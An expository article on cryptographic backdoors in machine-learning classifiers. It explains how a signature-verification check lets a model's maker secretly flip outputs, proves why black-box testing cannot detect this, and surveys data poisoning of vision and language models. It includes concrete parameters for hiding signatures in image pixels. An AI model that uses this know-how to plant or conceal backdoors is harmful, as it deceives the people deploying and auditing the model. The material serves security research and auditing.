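# Digital-Signature Backdoors in Neural Networks

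## Backdoors, digital signatures and efficient adversaries

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism, planted by the model's maker, that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output on an input of their choice. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves normally. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a digital signature, the standard tool for checking that a message comes from its claimed sender, can be used to build such a backdoor into any classifier. They also proved that finding this backdoor is infeasible for anyone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

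The four researchers use the running example of a bank that wants software to decide on loan applications. The bank lacks the expertise or computing power to build the software, so it hires an outside provider called Snoogle. Snoogle delivers a classifier, a function that takes an input (here the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount) and returns one label from a fixed list (here approve or deny).

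Snoogle trains the classifier. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, layers of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights. A training program runs the network on labelled examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. On delivery, the bank can test the network on validation data, labelled examples that the bank held back from training. If the network classifies enough of them correctly, the bank accepts it.

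A dishonest provider can pass this test easily, because the test only measures accuracy on typical applications. Suppose Snoogle builds in a backdoor that responds to the last few digits of the loan amount. A customer whom the bank would have refused $20,000 asks for $20,013.57, and the classifier approves. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling each customer which digits to change. The bank's held-back records will almost certainly contain no application that triggers the backdoor, so the model will score the same as the clean model that honest training would have returned.

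A perturbation is a small change to an input. If a classifier labels an input correctly but a slightly perturbed copy incorrectly, that copy is an adversarial example. Adversarial examples arise without anyone planning them. Researchers first described them in 2013, and later work found that the reason they occur is partly geometric. For any nontrivial classifier, a random input made up of d numbers usually lies within a distance of order √d of the boundary between two labels.

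A triggered input is one that somebody has altered slightly with the backdoor key to activate the backdoor. It can look just like an adversarial example, but Goldwasser and colleagues stress several differences. Anyone might find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas making a triggered input requires the key. A backdoor can also exist in a model that would have had no adversarial examples if trained honestly. Finally, the change to the input can be much smaller, around d^ε for some small positive ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, and ignoring constant factors, the change is 10 for a triggered input, compared with 100 for a natural adversarial example.

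### Checking without being able to make

The bank holds the classifier, and the classifier has to recognise triggered inputs. Yet the bank must not be able to produce one. A password stored in the model would fail here, since whoever read it could use it. Digital signatures separate the two abilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed them in the 1970s as a replacement for handwritten signatures, and a signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

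- Gen makes a random pair of keys, a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ and either accepts or rejects.

Anyone with vk can run Verify. What "only the owner can sign" should mean took longer to settle. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that cryptographers had been calling schemes secure without specifying the attack. Their answer was to give the attacker a great deal of help and to count almost any success as a break. Cryptographers now usually present the definition as a game:

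1. A referee runs Gen, keeps sk and gives vk to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends the referee messages of its choice and gets back a valid signature on each. It may choose every message in the light of the signatures so far.
3. The attacker outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*. It wins if Verify accepts them and it never asked for a signature on m\*.

The second step is realistic, since a notary who signs more or less arbitrary documents on demand gives an attacker the same help. The help also matters mathematically, as a scheme by Michael Rabin shows. In this scheme, the public key is a product N of two large primes, and a signature on m is a square root of m modulo N (a number whose square leaves remainder m on division by N). If an attacker cannot choose what the owner signs, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring N. An attacker who can choose picks a number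 x and asks for a signature on x² modulo N.

If N = 77 and x = 10, the message is 100 − 77 = 23. Its square roots modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the signer does not know which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds 10 to get 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If the signer returns 32, the sum is 42, which shares the factor 7. The other two roots do not yield a factor, so the attacker tries again. After a couple of requests on average, the attacker can factor N and then sign any message.

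The third step of the game is equally strict, since a forgery counts even if the message is nonsense. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest conceded that such a forgery may be only a minor nuisance to the signer. It would be serious for a backdoor, because someone testing the model only needs an input that activates the backdoor, whether or not the input makes sense.

Some schemes, including the 1988 one, allow many valid signatures on the same message. In the ordinary game, an attacker does not win by turning an old signature into a different one on the same message. A stronger version of the game counts this as a forgery and excludes only message-signature pairs that the attacker was given. Goldwasser and colleagues use the strong version. Otherwise, an outsider who altered an old signature in this way could create a new triggered input.

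### Efficient attackers and negligible chances

No scheme can reduce the attacker's chance of winning to zero. An attacker might guess a valid signature, and one with unlimited time could try every possible signature until Verify accepted one. The definition therefore limits the attacker's running time and allows a tiny probability that the attacker succeeds. Both limits depend on the security parameter n, which the owner chooses when making the keys and which sets their length.

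An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time: it may toss coins, and its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. A signature scheme is unforgeable when every efficient attacker wins the game with at most negligible probability. For the strong version, with A standing for the attacker, this reads

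$$\Pr[\text{Verify}(vk, m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{accept, and } A \text{ never received } \sigma^* \text{ for } m^*] \le \text{negl}(n).$$

Suppose signatures are n bits long, exactly one is valid for each message, and the attacker can do no better than guess. One guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 128 is about 3 in 10³⁹. A machine making a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would succeed with a probability of only about 1 in 10²⁰. If each attempt instead succeeded with probability 1/n², or 1 in 16,384 at n = 128, an attacker could expect one success in 16,384 attempts, which a computer can easily make. Repeating an attack polynomially many times can raise a success probability like 1/n² to near certainty, but it cannot make a negligible probability non-negligible.

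The definition describes what happens as n grows, so by itself it gives no guarantee for any particular n. Even 2⁻ⁿ stays below 1/n¹⁰ only from n = 59 onwards. People who deploy signatures therefore choose key lengths by estimating how much computation the best attacks they know would need.

Whether unforgeable signature schemes exist depends on whether one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every efficient algorithm given only f(x), for a random x, has a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

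Rompel's *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990) completed the proof that secure signature schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. The proof that one-way functions are necessary is short. Let f map the random bits that Gen uses to the resulting verification key. Anyone who could invert f could take a verification key, recover random bits that produce it, and run Gen on those bits to get a working signing key. So f must be one-way in any secure scheme.

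The other direction is hard. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had already built signatures from one-way hash functions, which compress their input so that, given one input, nobody can efficiently find a second with the same output. Rompel described how to build such a hash function from any one-way function. Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, remarked that no complete proof of this step had been published, though they treat the result as fundamental. Rompel uses the ordinary definition of security, while Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for strong unforgeability and credit the same line of work.

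Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures and almost all of the rest of modern cryptography need them. If signature backdoors were impossible because no secure signature scheme exists, online banking would be insecure too.

The last definition needed for the theory is computational indistinguishability, which applies to two sources of data, each with a version for every n. An observer receives a sample from one of the sources and outputs 1 or 0. The observer's advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on samples from the first source and on samples from the second. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient observer has a negligible advantage.

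Two distributions may be very different even if no efficient observer can tell them apart. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is an algorithm that stretches a short random input into a longer string that is meant to look random. One that turns 128 random bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, a fraction of about 3 in 10³⁹. An observer with unlimited time could list all its outputs and almost always recognize a truly random string. If the generator is good, an efficient observer can do hardly better than guess whether a string is truly random. Claims about undetectable backdoors have the same form, but they concern models instead of strings.

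### Backdoors in cryptography itself

Cryptographers studied dishonest designers long before machine learning researchers did. Young and Yung (1997), in *Kleptography*, studied how a designer could use cryptography to plant a backdoor in a cryptographic system and protect the backdoor with a key so that only the designer can use it. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Cliptography*, point out that crippling attacks remain possible even when the subverted system's output is indistinguishable from that of an honest implementation.

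The best-known case is Dual EC, a pseudorandom generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted in June 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history. An elliptic curve is a set of points with an addition rule, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on such a curve. In simplified form, it holds a secret number s, outputs sQ, and derives its next secret from sP.

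Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e with P = eQ. That person can multiply a single output by e to get e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which gives the next secret and hence every later output. Anyone else would have to compute e from P and Q, a discrete logarithm problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible on curves of this size.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly pointed out this possibility in August 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the standard. In September 2013, press reports based on classified memos said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, and it was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library. According to Reuters, the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

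The public discovery in 2007 offers defenders only limited comfort. Shumow and Ferguson showed from the published design that a key might exist, but they could not show that anyone held it, and that uncertainty was enough for the standard to remain in place for years.

### Backdoors made by poisoning the training data

In *BadNets*, the machine-learning researchers Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) also consider a customer who outsources training, but their customer specifies the network's architecture and the trainer returns only the weights. The trainer therefore can't use the simplest backdoor, a second network that runs beside the first, detects a trigger and overrides the answer. Instead, the trainer poisons the training data with examples that carry the trigger and a false label, and ordinary training encodes the backdoor in the weights.

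Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US street signs to respond to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. When they retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

An attacker can poison a model without controlling its training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can only slip documents into a language model's training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger string. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. Planting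 a signature backdoor requires more access, because the attacker has to be the model's maker or somebody else able to alter the model.

A poisoned model learns to respond to a fixed trigger pattern. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that the same pattern is meant to work on any input. This is a weakness, because anyone who sees one stop sign doctored with Post-it notes can copy the trigger. Poisoning may also leave traces in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues cite statistical defences which suggest that backdoors of this kind are unlikely to be undetectable in a strict sense.

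Until 2022 such judgements rested mostly on trial and error, with new attacks beating old defences and vice versa. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s.

The signature backdoor returns to the side-by-side design that Gu and colleagues had to give up, and it needs no poisoned data. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it does not need fine-tuning (a further round of training) either, so the backdoor's author can attach it to a finished classifier. The trigger is a valid signature on the rest of the input, so a signature copied from one loan application to another will generally fail the check.

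## How a signature check is turned into a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. The model's maker runs Backdoor instead of honest training. Anyone with the backdoor key can later run Activate to change the model's output on a particular input.

- Backdoor takes labelled examples and the security parameter n, and returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk.
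- Activate takes an input x and the key bk, and returns a triggered input x′.

Suppose the classifier gives one of two labels, +1 (approve) or −1 (deny). The pair is a γ-backdoor if, for every input x in some set S,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \text{where } x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk).$$

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs under some fixed measure, and S contains the inputs on which the backdoor works. To reverse a label, Activate must first determine the label, so the key may include a full copy of the model.

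Without the bound γ, the definition would be almost trivial to satisfy, because Activate could replace a weak loan application with another customer's strong one, which an honest model would also approve.

The definition does not require a backdoor to be secret. A model that approves every loan application whose amount ends in 57 cents, and otherwise behaves normally, has a backdoor under this definition, even though anyone who notices the pattern can use it. Here S is the set of applications the model would normally refuse. Undetectability and non-replicability are additional requirements, each defined separately.

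Some models return a score between −1 and +1 instead of a label. For these, Activate also receives a target of +1 or −1, and the score on x′ must come within some β of the target.

### A warm-up with parities

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a version that uses no cryptography. Let N be a network that reads d numbers. The maker divides the d coordinates into n groups I₁, …, Iₙ of nearly equal size and draws a secret string v of n random bits. A coordinate counts as 1 if it is zero or positive and as 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The check succeeds if every group's parity matches the corresponding bit of v:

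$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \text{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \Big).$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for parity, ⋀ means that all n conditions must hold, and sgn gives the 1 or 0 just described. The maker also picks one coordinate, x_out, to carry the desired answer. The backdoored network N′ returns N(x) when the check fails and the sign of x_out when it succeeds.

If an input x is fixed before the maker draws v, its n parities are fixed too. Each random bit of v matches its parity with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all n match, and the backdoor fires by accident, with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2048, a value that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, this is about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶.

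If the bank tests m applications chosen without information about v, the expected number that trigger the backdoor is m × 2⁻ⁿ. This holds however strange the applications are, because the randomness comes from the string and not from the input.

Someone who knows v and the groups can trigger the backdoor by flipping the signs of coordinates. In any group that doesn't contain x_out, one flip is enough to correct a wrong parity. The group with x_out needs two flips if x_out has the wrong sign but the group's parity is already right, because flipping x_out makes the parity wrong and a second flip in the same group has to restore it. Triggering the backdoor therefore changes at most (n − 1) + 2 = n + 1 coordinates.

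In this example, 12 coordinates are split into 3 groups of four, the secret string is 101, and the last coordinate is x_out. The key holder wants the output to be +1.

| Group | Original values | Parity | Secret bit | Triggered values | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.7, **0.2**, 0.4, −0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.3, 0.8, **−0.1**, 0.5 | 0 |
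| 3 | 0.6, −0.4, −0.7, −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6, **0.4**, −0.7, **0.1** | 1 |

The original input has parities 0, 1 and 1, so it would fire for only one of the eight possible strings, 011, which matches the formula's 2⁻³ chance. This input is also a worst case for the key holder. Groups 1 and 2 need one flip each, and group 3 needs two because x_out starts negative, for a total of 4, or n + 1.

Flipping a coordinate's sign moves it by twice its size, so the key holder changes the input least by flipping coordinates near zero. The largest move in the example is 0.8, from −0.4 to 0.4. Since no coordinate grows in size, a triggered input stays within the range of ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with attacks that alter a single coordinate by an enormous amount, a change an observer could easily notice.

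This construction has the same weakness as a stored password. The network has to contain v to compare the parities with it, so anyone who can read the network can find the groups and v, and can then trigger the backdoor as easily as its maker.

An observer can also recover the secret from triggered inputs. In the example, someone who knows the groups can compute the parities of one triggered input and read off 101. Someone who doesn't know the groups needs more triggered inputs, but each parity condition is a linear equation modulo 2, and such equations are easy to solve. With d coordinates and n groups, d − n + 1 sufficiently varied triggered inputs are enough to determine exactly which sign patterns activate the backdoor, or ten inputs for 12 coordinates and 3 groups. A bank that kept records of approved applications and later learned which were fraudulent might be able to work out the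 trigger.

### Replacing the string with a signature

The fix is to give the model a verification key instead of the secret string. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both undetectable with black-box access and non-replicable. Both properties follow from unforgeability. Black-box access means being able only to submit inputs and see outputs. Non-replicable means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the signing key to make new ones.

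Suppose that signatures are n bits long and that the model's input is a string of d bits, with d larger than n + 1. The maker trains a clean model h honestly, runs Gen to get a signing key sk and a verification key vk, and reads every input as three consecutive pieces (w, y, σ). The last piece, σ, has n bits and is the place for a signature. The piece y is a single bit that encodes the desired output, and w is everything else, d − n − 1 bits in all. The backdoored model is

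$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(vk, (w, y), \sigma) = \text{accept} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since (−1)⁰ = 1 and (−1)¹ = −1, setting y = 0 asks for approval and y = 1 for denial. The backdoor key is the signing key, and Activate works as follows:

1. It leaves w as it is.
2. It sets y to 0 or 1, depending on the output that the key holder wants.
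3. It computes a signature on (w, y) with sk and writes it over the old σ.

Verify accepts the result, so the model returns exactly +1 or −1, as requested. In the score version of the definition, β is therefore 0. The construction works on every input, including those the clean model gets wrong.

An ordinary input also has bits in the positions of y and σ, and the clean model h uses them like any others. An ordinary loan application does not contain a signature, so when the verifier checks the application's last n bits as a signature, it rejects them, and the application gets the decision that h would have given.

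The bound on the change is easy to derive. The original input and the triggered one have the same w, so they can differ only in the single bit y and the n bits of σ. That makes at most n + 1 changed bits. Each changed bit goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 and so adds exactly 1 to the squared Euclidean distance:

$$\|x - x'\|^2 = \text{number of changed bits} \le n + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \sqrt{n+1}.$$

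For a 512-bit signature, this allows at most 513 changed bits and a distance of at most about 22.6. About half of the old bits will already match the new signature by chance, so the typical change is closer to 256 bits and a distance of 16.

The signature covers w so that a customer who has bought an approval can't copy it into a friend's application. It has to cover y for a similar reason. Suppose Snoogle signed only w. A customer who paid for an approval would receive (w, 0, σ), and anyone who got hold of that application could change y from 0 to 1. The signature would still be valid, and the model would deny the loan. The altered application would be a working triggered input for a request that nobody had signed, so the backdoor would no longer be non-replicable.

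The signature can't cover its own bits, but strong unforgeability prevents outsiders from altering them to make another valid signature. So anyone who makes a new triggered input without the key, even by changing a single bit of an old one, has forged a signature.

They also make the trigger fragile. If the bank corrects a misspelled street name after the customer has submitted a triggered application, w changes, the signature fails, and the model makes the decision it would have made without the backdoor. The same happens if someone compresses or resizes a triggered image.

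The theorem concerns strings of bits, but Goldwasser and colleagues mention easy extensions to real-valued inputs. The sign of each number can carry one bit of the signature, as in the warm-up. Alternatively, a whole coordinate can hold the signature, although an ordinary 32-bit number can fit only a sixteenth of a 512-bit signature.

### Whether a real signature fits

In practice, the loan example does not meet the condition d > n + 1. Snoogle's customer changed four digits of the requested amount, which hold about 13 bits. If the signature were that short, the bank could find a trigger for any application by trying all 10,000 endings. A 512-bit signature would need 155 decimal digits of free space, which no loan amount has. The example illustrates the purpose of a backdoor well, but the theorem needs larger inputs, such as images.

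A signature also fits naturally in the lowest bits of an image's pixels. A greyscale image usually stores each pixel's brightness as an 8-bit number from 0 to 255. Changing the lowest bit moves the brightness by one level, which a viewer won't notice, whereas changing the highest bit moves it by 128. The bound of n + 1 changed bits counts every changed bit equally, so the maker has to put y and σ where changes are hard to see.

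A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 lowest bits. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, a scheme whose signatures have exactly 512 bits. The US Digital Signature Standard includes EdDSA, the family Ed25519 belongs to (NIST, 2023). The signature and the single bit y take up 513 of the lowest bits. The remaining 271, along with the upper seven bits of every pixel, become part of w. Writing the signature and y into the image changes no pixel by more than one level. Ed448, the larger scheme in the same specification, has 912-bit signatures, which do not fit.

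Ed25519 also guards against altered signatures. Half of each signature encodes a whole number, and adding a fixed public number L to it does not change the result of the verification equation. Anyone could use this to turn one valid signature into another, so Josefsson and Liusvaara require the verifier to reject any value that is not between 0 and L − 1.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute an Ed25519 signing key from the verification key, so a customer who kept the model until such a machine existed could use the backdoor. A maker worried about this would choose a post-quantum scheme, one that should also resist quantum computers. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies such a scheme, ML-DSA, which cryptographers believe to be strongly unforgeable, as the theorem requires. Its signatures are much longer than Ed25519's, at 2,420, 3,309 or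 4,627 bytes depending on the security level.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue, has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 lowest bits. The shortest ML-DSA signature has 2,420 × 8 = 19,360 bits, more than six times as many. The whole image has 24,576 bits, so the condition d > n + 1 holds and the theorem applies, but the signature would fill 79% of the image. Even if the maker used the lowest bits first, the signature would reach the seventh bit of some colour values and could change them by more than 64 levels out of 255. The triggered image would look like noise. ML-DSA's 3,309-byte signature would not fit at all, because the image has only 3,072 bytes.

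Larger images remove this difficulty. The lowest bits of an 81 by 81 colour image can hold the shortest ML-DSA signature, and those of a 112 by 112 image can hold the longest. A post-quantum backdoor therefore needs only modestly larger inputs, and photographs from any modern camera are far larger than this.

### The same check used to make a classifier robust

Three years before the backdoor construction, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, put a signature check inside a classifier as a defence, to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples. Earlier work on provable defences tried to show that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of an input. Garg and colleagues asked whether it might be enough that no efficient attacker can find one.

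The construction starts from any classifier h that errs on a small fraction α of ordinary inputs but has many adversarial examples. It then changes the task so that every legitimate input x arrives with a signature σ on x. The new classifier verifies the signature and returns h(x) if the signature is valid and no label otherwise.

Changing only σ doesn't help an attacker, because h's output doesn't depend on σ. An attacker who changes x must forge a signature on the new x. Efficient attackers therefore succeed with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, but an attacker with unlimited time can still find an adversarial example and forge a signature for it.

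This sketch assumes that the learner knows the verification key, although a learner normally sees only labelled examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a fresh pair of keys for every example and include the verification key in the input. To prevent an attacker from substituting another key, the input contains the key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding that lets the classifier recover the original key even after someone has altered a fixed fraction of the bits. Substituting another key would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

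Some classifiers must always give an answer. A self-driving car, for example, must still act when it detects a suspicious traffic sign. For such cases, Garg and colleagues construct an artificial task in which the label is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. Legitimate inputs with label 1 contain many copies of the signature, so an attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 0 must spoil every copy, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited computing power can change every 0 to a 1. Since half of the inputs have label 0, the classifier is right at most half the time against an unlimited attacker.

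This second classifier is already close to a signature backdoor, because a person with the signing key for an input labelled 0 could change its label by overwriting one short signature. But this robust classifier needs a trusted source to sign every legitimate input, or at least every one with label 1. In a backdoored classifier, legitimate inputs carry no signature, and the key holder signs only the few inputs that should get a false label.

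This difference makes the attack far easier to apply than the defence, because a backdoor's maker needs no cooperation from whoever supplies the inputs. Cameras and loan applicants don't normally sign their data, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work for natural tasks such as image classification.

Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse against some classifier than unlimited attackers, and someone can efficiently generate typical inputs, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A signature backdoor in an otherwise robust classifier creates such a gap between attackers, because every input has a triggered input nearby that no efficient outsider can find. A backdoor of this kind therefore requires some assumption about computational hardness.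 That assumption might be weaker than the existence of one-way functions, since Garg and colleagues could not show that such a gap implies them.

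## Why queries alone do not reveal the backdoor

Testing a model for backdoors requires an idea of what a normal model looks like. Honestly trained classifiers also make odd mistakes, so a strange loan decision by itself is weak evidence of a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define undetectability relative to a particular honest training procedure, Train. Both Train and the malicious procedure, Backdoor, make random choices, so each can produce many different models from the same data. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data, the models Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces.

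Whether a signature verifier in the classifier is suspicious depends on Train. If Train produces only ordinary neural networks, a verifier is a strong clue that the classifier has a backdoor. Finding one would prove nothing if the bank had ordered a classifier that checks signatures for some legitimate purpose.

The definition comes in three grades, which differ in what the tester can see:

- With statistic access, the tester sees only averages over ordinary data, such as the error rate. The backdoor passes if no average on an agreed list differs by more than some ε between the two kinds of model.
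- With black-box access, the tester submits inputs of its choice and sees the outputs. It can choose each query in the light of earlier answers.
- With white-box access, the tester receives the full description of the model. For a neural network, this means every weight and connection.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, explain that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability because a tester who has the whole model can run every black-box test and also inspect its internals. They leave out the statistical grade of undetectability.

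The signature backdoor achieves the black-box grade. Writing A^h for a tester A that can query the model h, and letting 1 stand for the verdict "backdoored", the requirement is that every efficient A satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1]\Big| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

### The proof

The proof compares two runs of the same tester, A, using the same coin tosses. A queries the clean model h in one run and the backdoored model h̃, built from h, in the other.

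1. On any input without a valid signature, h̃ returns exactly what h returns.
2. A's first query is the same in both runs, because A has not seen any answers yet. Unless this query contains a valid signature, the answers are the same, so A's second query is the same as well, and so on. The two runs can diverge only after A submits a valid signature.
3. If A never submits one, it reaches the same verdict in both runs. A's advantage is therefore at most p, the probability that one of its queries contains a valid signature.
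4. Anyone could use A to forge signatures. The forger takes a verification key from the referee of the signature game, trains a clean model, and answers A's queries with it. The forger also runs Verify on every query and hands in the first one that Verify accepts. This forger wins with probability p.
5. Train, A and Verify are all efficient, so the forger is efficient too. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, p must be negligible.

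Suppose each query has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature. A tester that makes 2⁴⁰ queries, about 1.1 trillion, succeeds with probability at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷. At a thousand queries a second, this test would take 35 years. The probability is only a rough heuristic because it assumes the tester guesses, whereas a forger might exploit the mathematical structure of a real scheme.

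The secret string from the parity warm-up would hide the backdoor from queries just as well as a digital signature does. Until a query matches all n parities, each answer rules out only the string that was guessed. A tester with q queries therefore finds the backdoor with probability at most q × 2⁻ⁿ, however much computing power it has.

### What a reader of the weights still cannot do

Suppose the bank opens the file and finds the verifier and the verification key, which is quite possible because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide either in this construction. With the parity version, the bank could use the backdoor at once. With the signature version, it still can't efficiently find a single input on which h̃ and h differ. Any such input must contain a valid signature, and the bank has the verification key but not the signing key, which puts it in the same position as the attacker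 in the signature game.

The bank could therefore be certain that the mechanism exists but still be unable to produce an application that the model wrongly approves. Shumow and Ferguson could similarly describe the Dual EC backdoor but not use it. A later section covers what else the weights might reveal and whether a maker can hide the verifier.

The same argument shows that the backdoor changes the model's accuracy by at most a negligible amount. If h̃ and h disagreed on a noticeable fraction of ordinary loan applications, anyone could forge a signature by picking applications at random until the two models disagreed on one.

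### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the tester is efficient and that the signature scheme is unforgeable. It also assumes that the tester sees only outputs and that nobody has given it a triggered input.

With unlimited computing time, someone who can read the weights could find a valid signature by exhaustive search. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about the secret of a different backdoor of their own. Extra computing time is less useful to a tester who can only query the model, because they don't know the verification key and have to submit every guess to the model.

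Unforgeability could fail because of a flaw in the scheme or in its implementation. Some flaws would help a reader of the weights but not a tester with only queries. For example, if someone discovered how to compute signing keys from verification keys, a tester would still need the verification key. Other flaws would help both. If a faulty verifier accepted an all-zero signature, a completely black image could trigger the backdoor, and a tester might well try one.

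### Four auditors

How much the other two assumptions matter depends on what an auditor has to work with. Suppose that four auditors examine Snoogle's loan classifier.

An auditor who tests the model on 10,000 held-out past applications faces the same problem the bank did when it accepted the model. Each application has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of triggering the backdoor, so the chance that any of them does is about 3 in 10³⁵. The error rate, the approval rate for each age group and every other average will therefore almost certainly match the clean model's.

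If the model returns a score, an auditor with unlimited queries can start from a refused application, make small changes, and keep those that move the score towards approval. This search can find natural adversarial examples, because the score often changes gradually near the boundary between two labels. It can't find a valid signature, because an attempt with 511 of 512 bits correct fails just as random bits do, so the score doesn't show which changes bring the attempt closer. Here "unlimited" means as many queries as an efficient tester can make, since an auditor who could try every input would eventually find a valid signature.

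In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view from experience with real systems. AI systems accept so many possible inputs that auditors who can only submit queries have to choose them by rules of thumb. They report that these methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. Better rules of thumb might solve this problem for other failures, but the proof shows that they cannot solve it for signature backdoors.

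An auditor who also holds the clean model h can compare its answer with h̃'s on any input. But having h doesn't help, because the auditor still needs a valid signature to find a difference. Few auditors will have h anyway, since a bank that had it would simply use it. Retraining is not a substitute, because a second honest run of Train would make different random choices and probably disagree with h̃ on some borderline applications. The auditor would have no reason to blame a backdoor for those disagreements.

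Queries can reveal the backdoor to an auditor whose logs contain a triggered input. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* also excludes this case, claiming only that nobody "without the backdoor samples" will notice the backdoor. If the auditor has the clean model as well, running the whole log through both models will expose any triggered application whose decision the backdoor changed.

Without the clean model, the auditor can exploit the trigger's fragility by changing one low-order bit in each logged application and resubmitting it. An ordinary application will almost always get the same decision, but a triggered one loses its valid signature and reverts to the clean model's decision, presumably the refusal that the customer paid to avoid. For a log of a million applications, this takes a million extra queries. The maker could make the test harder with error-correcting codes, which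 Goldwasser and colleagues mention as a way to let the backdoor survive small changes to a triggered input.

Even an auditor who finds a triggered application can't use it to make another, as the next section explains. Triggered inputs can be much more useful when the backdoor was planted through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a defender who has the model and a collection of inputs, each marked as triggered or ordinary. When an attacker poisons the training data, the model learns from labelled examples the rule that separates the two kinds of input, so the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same source, can run the procedure again and obtain a working copy of the rule.

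The difficulty of learning a rule from examples also limits attackers, who can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn that way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. Neither did better than chance on the other rule, where recovering it amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem.

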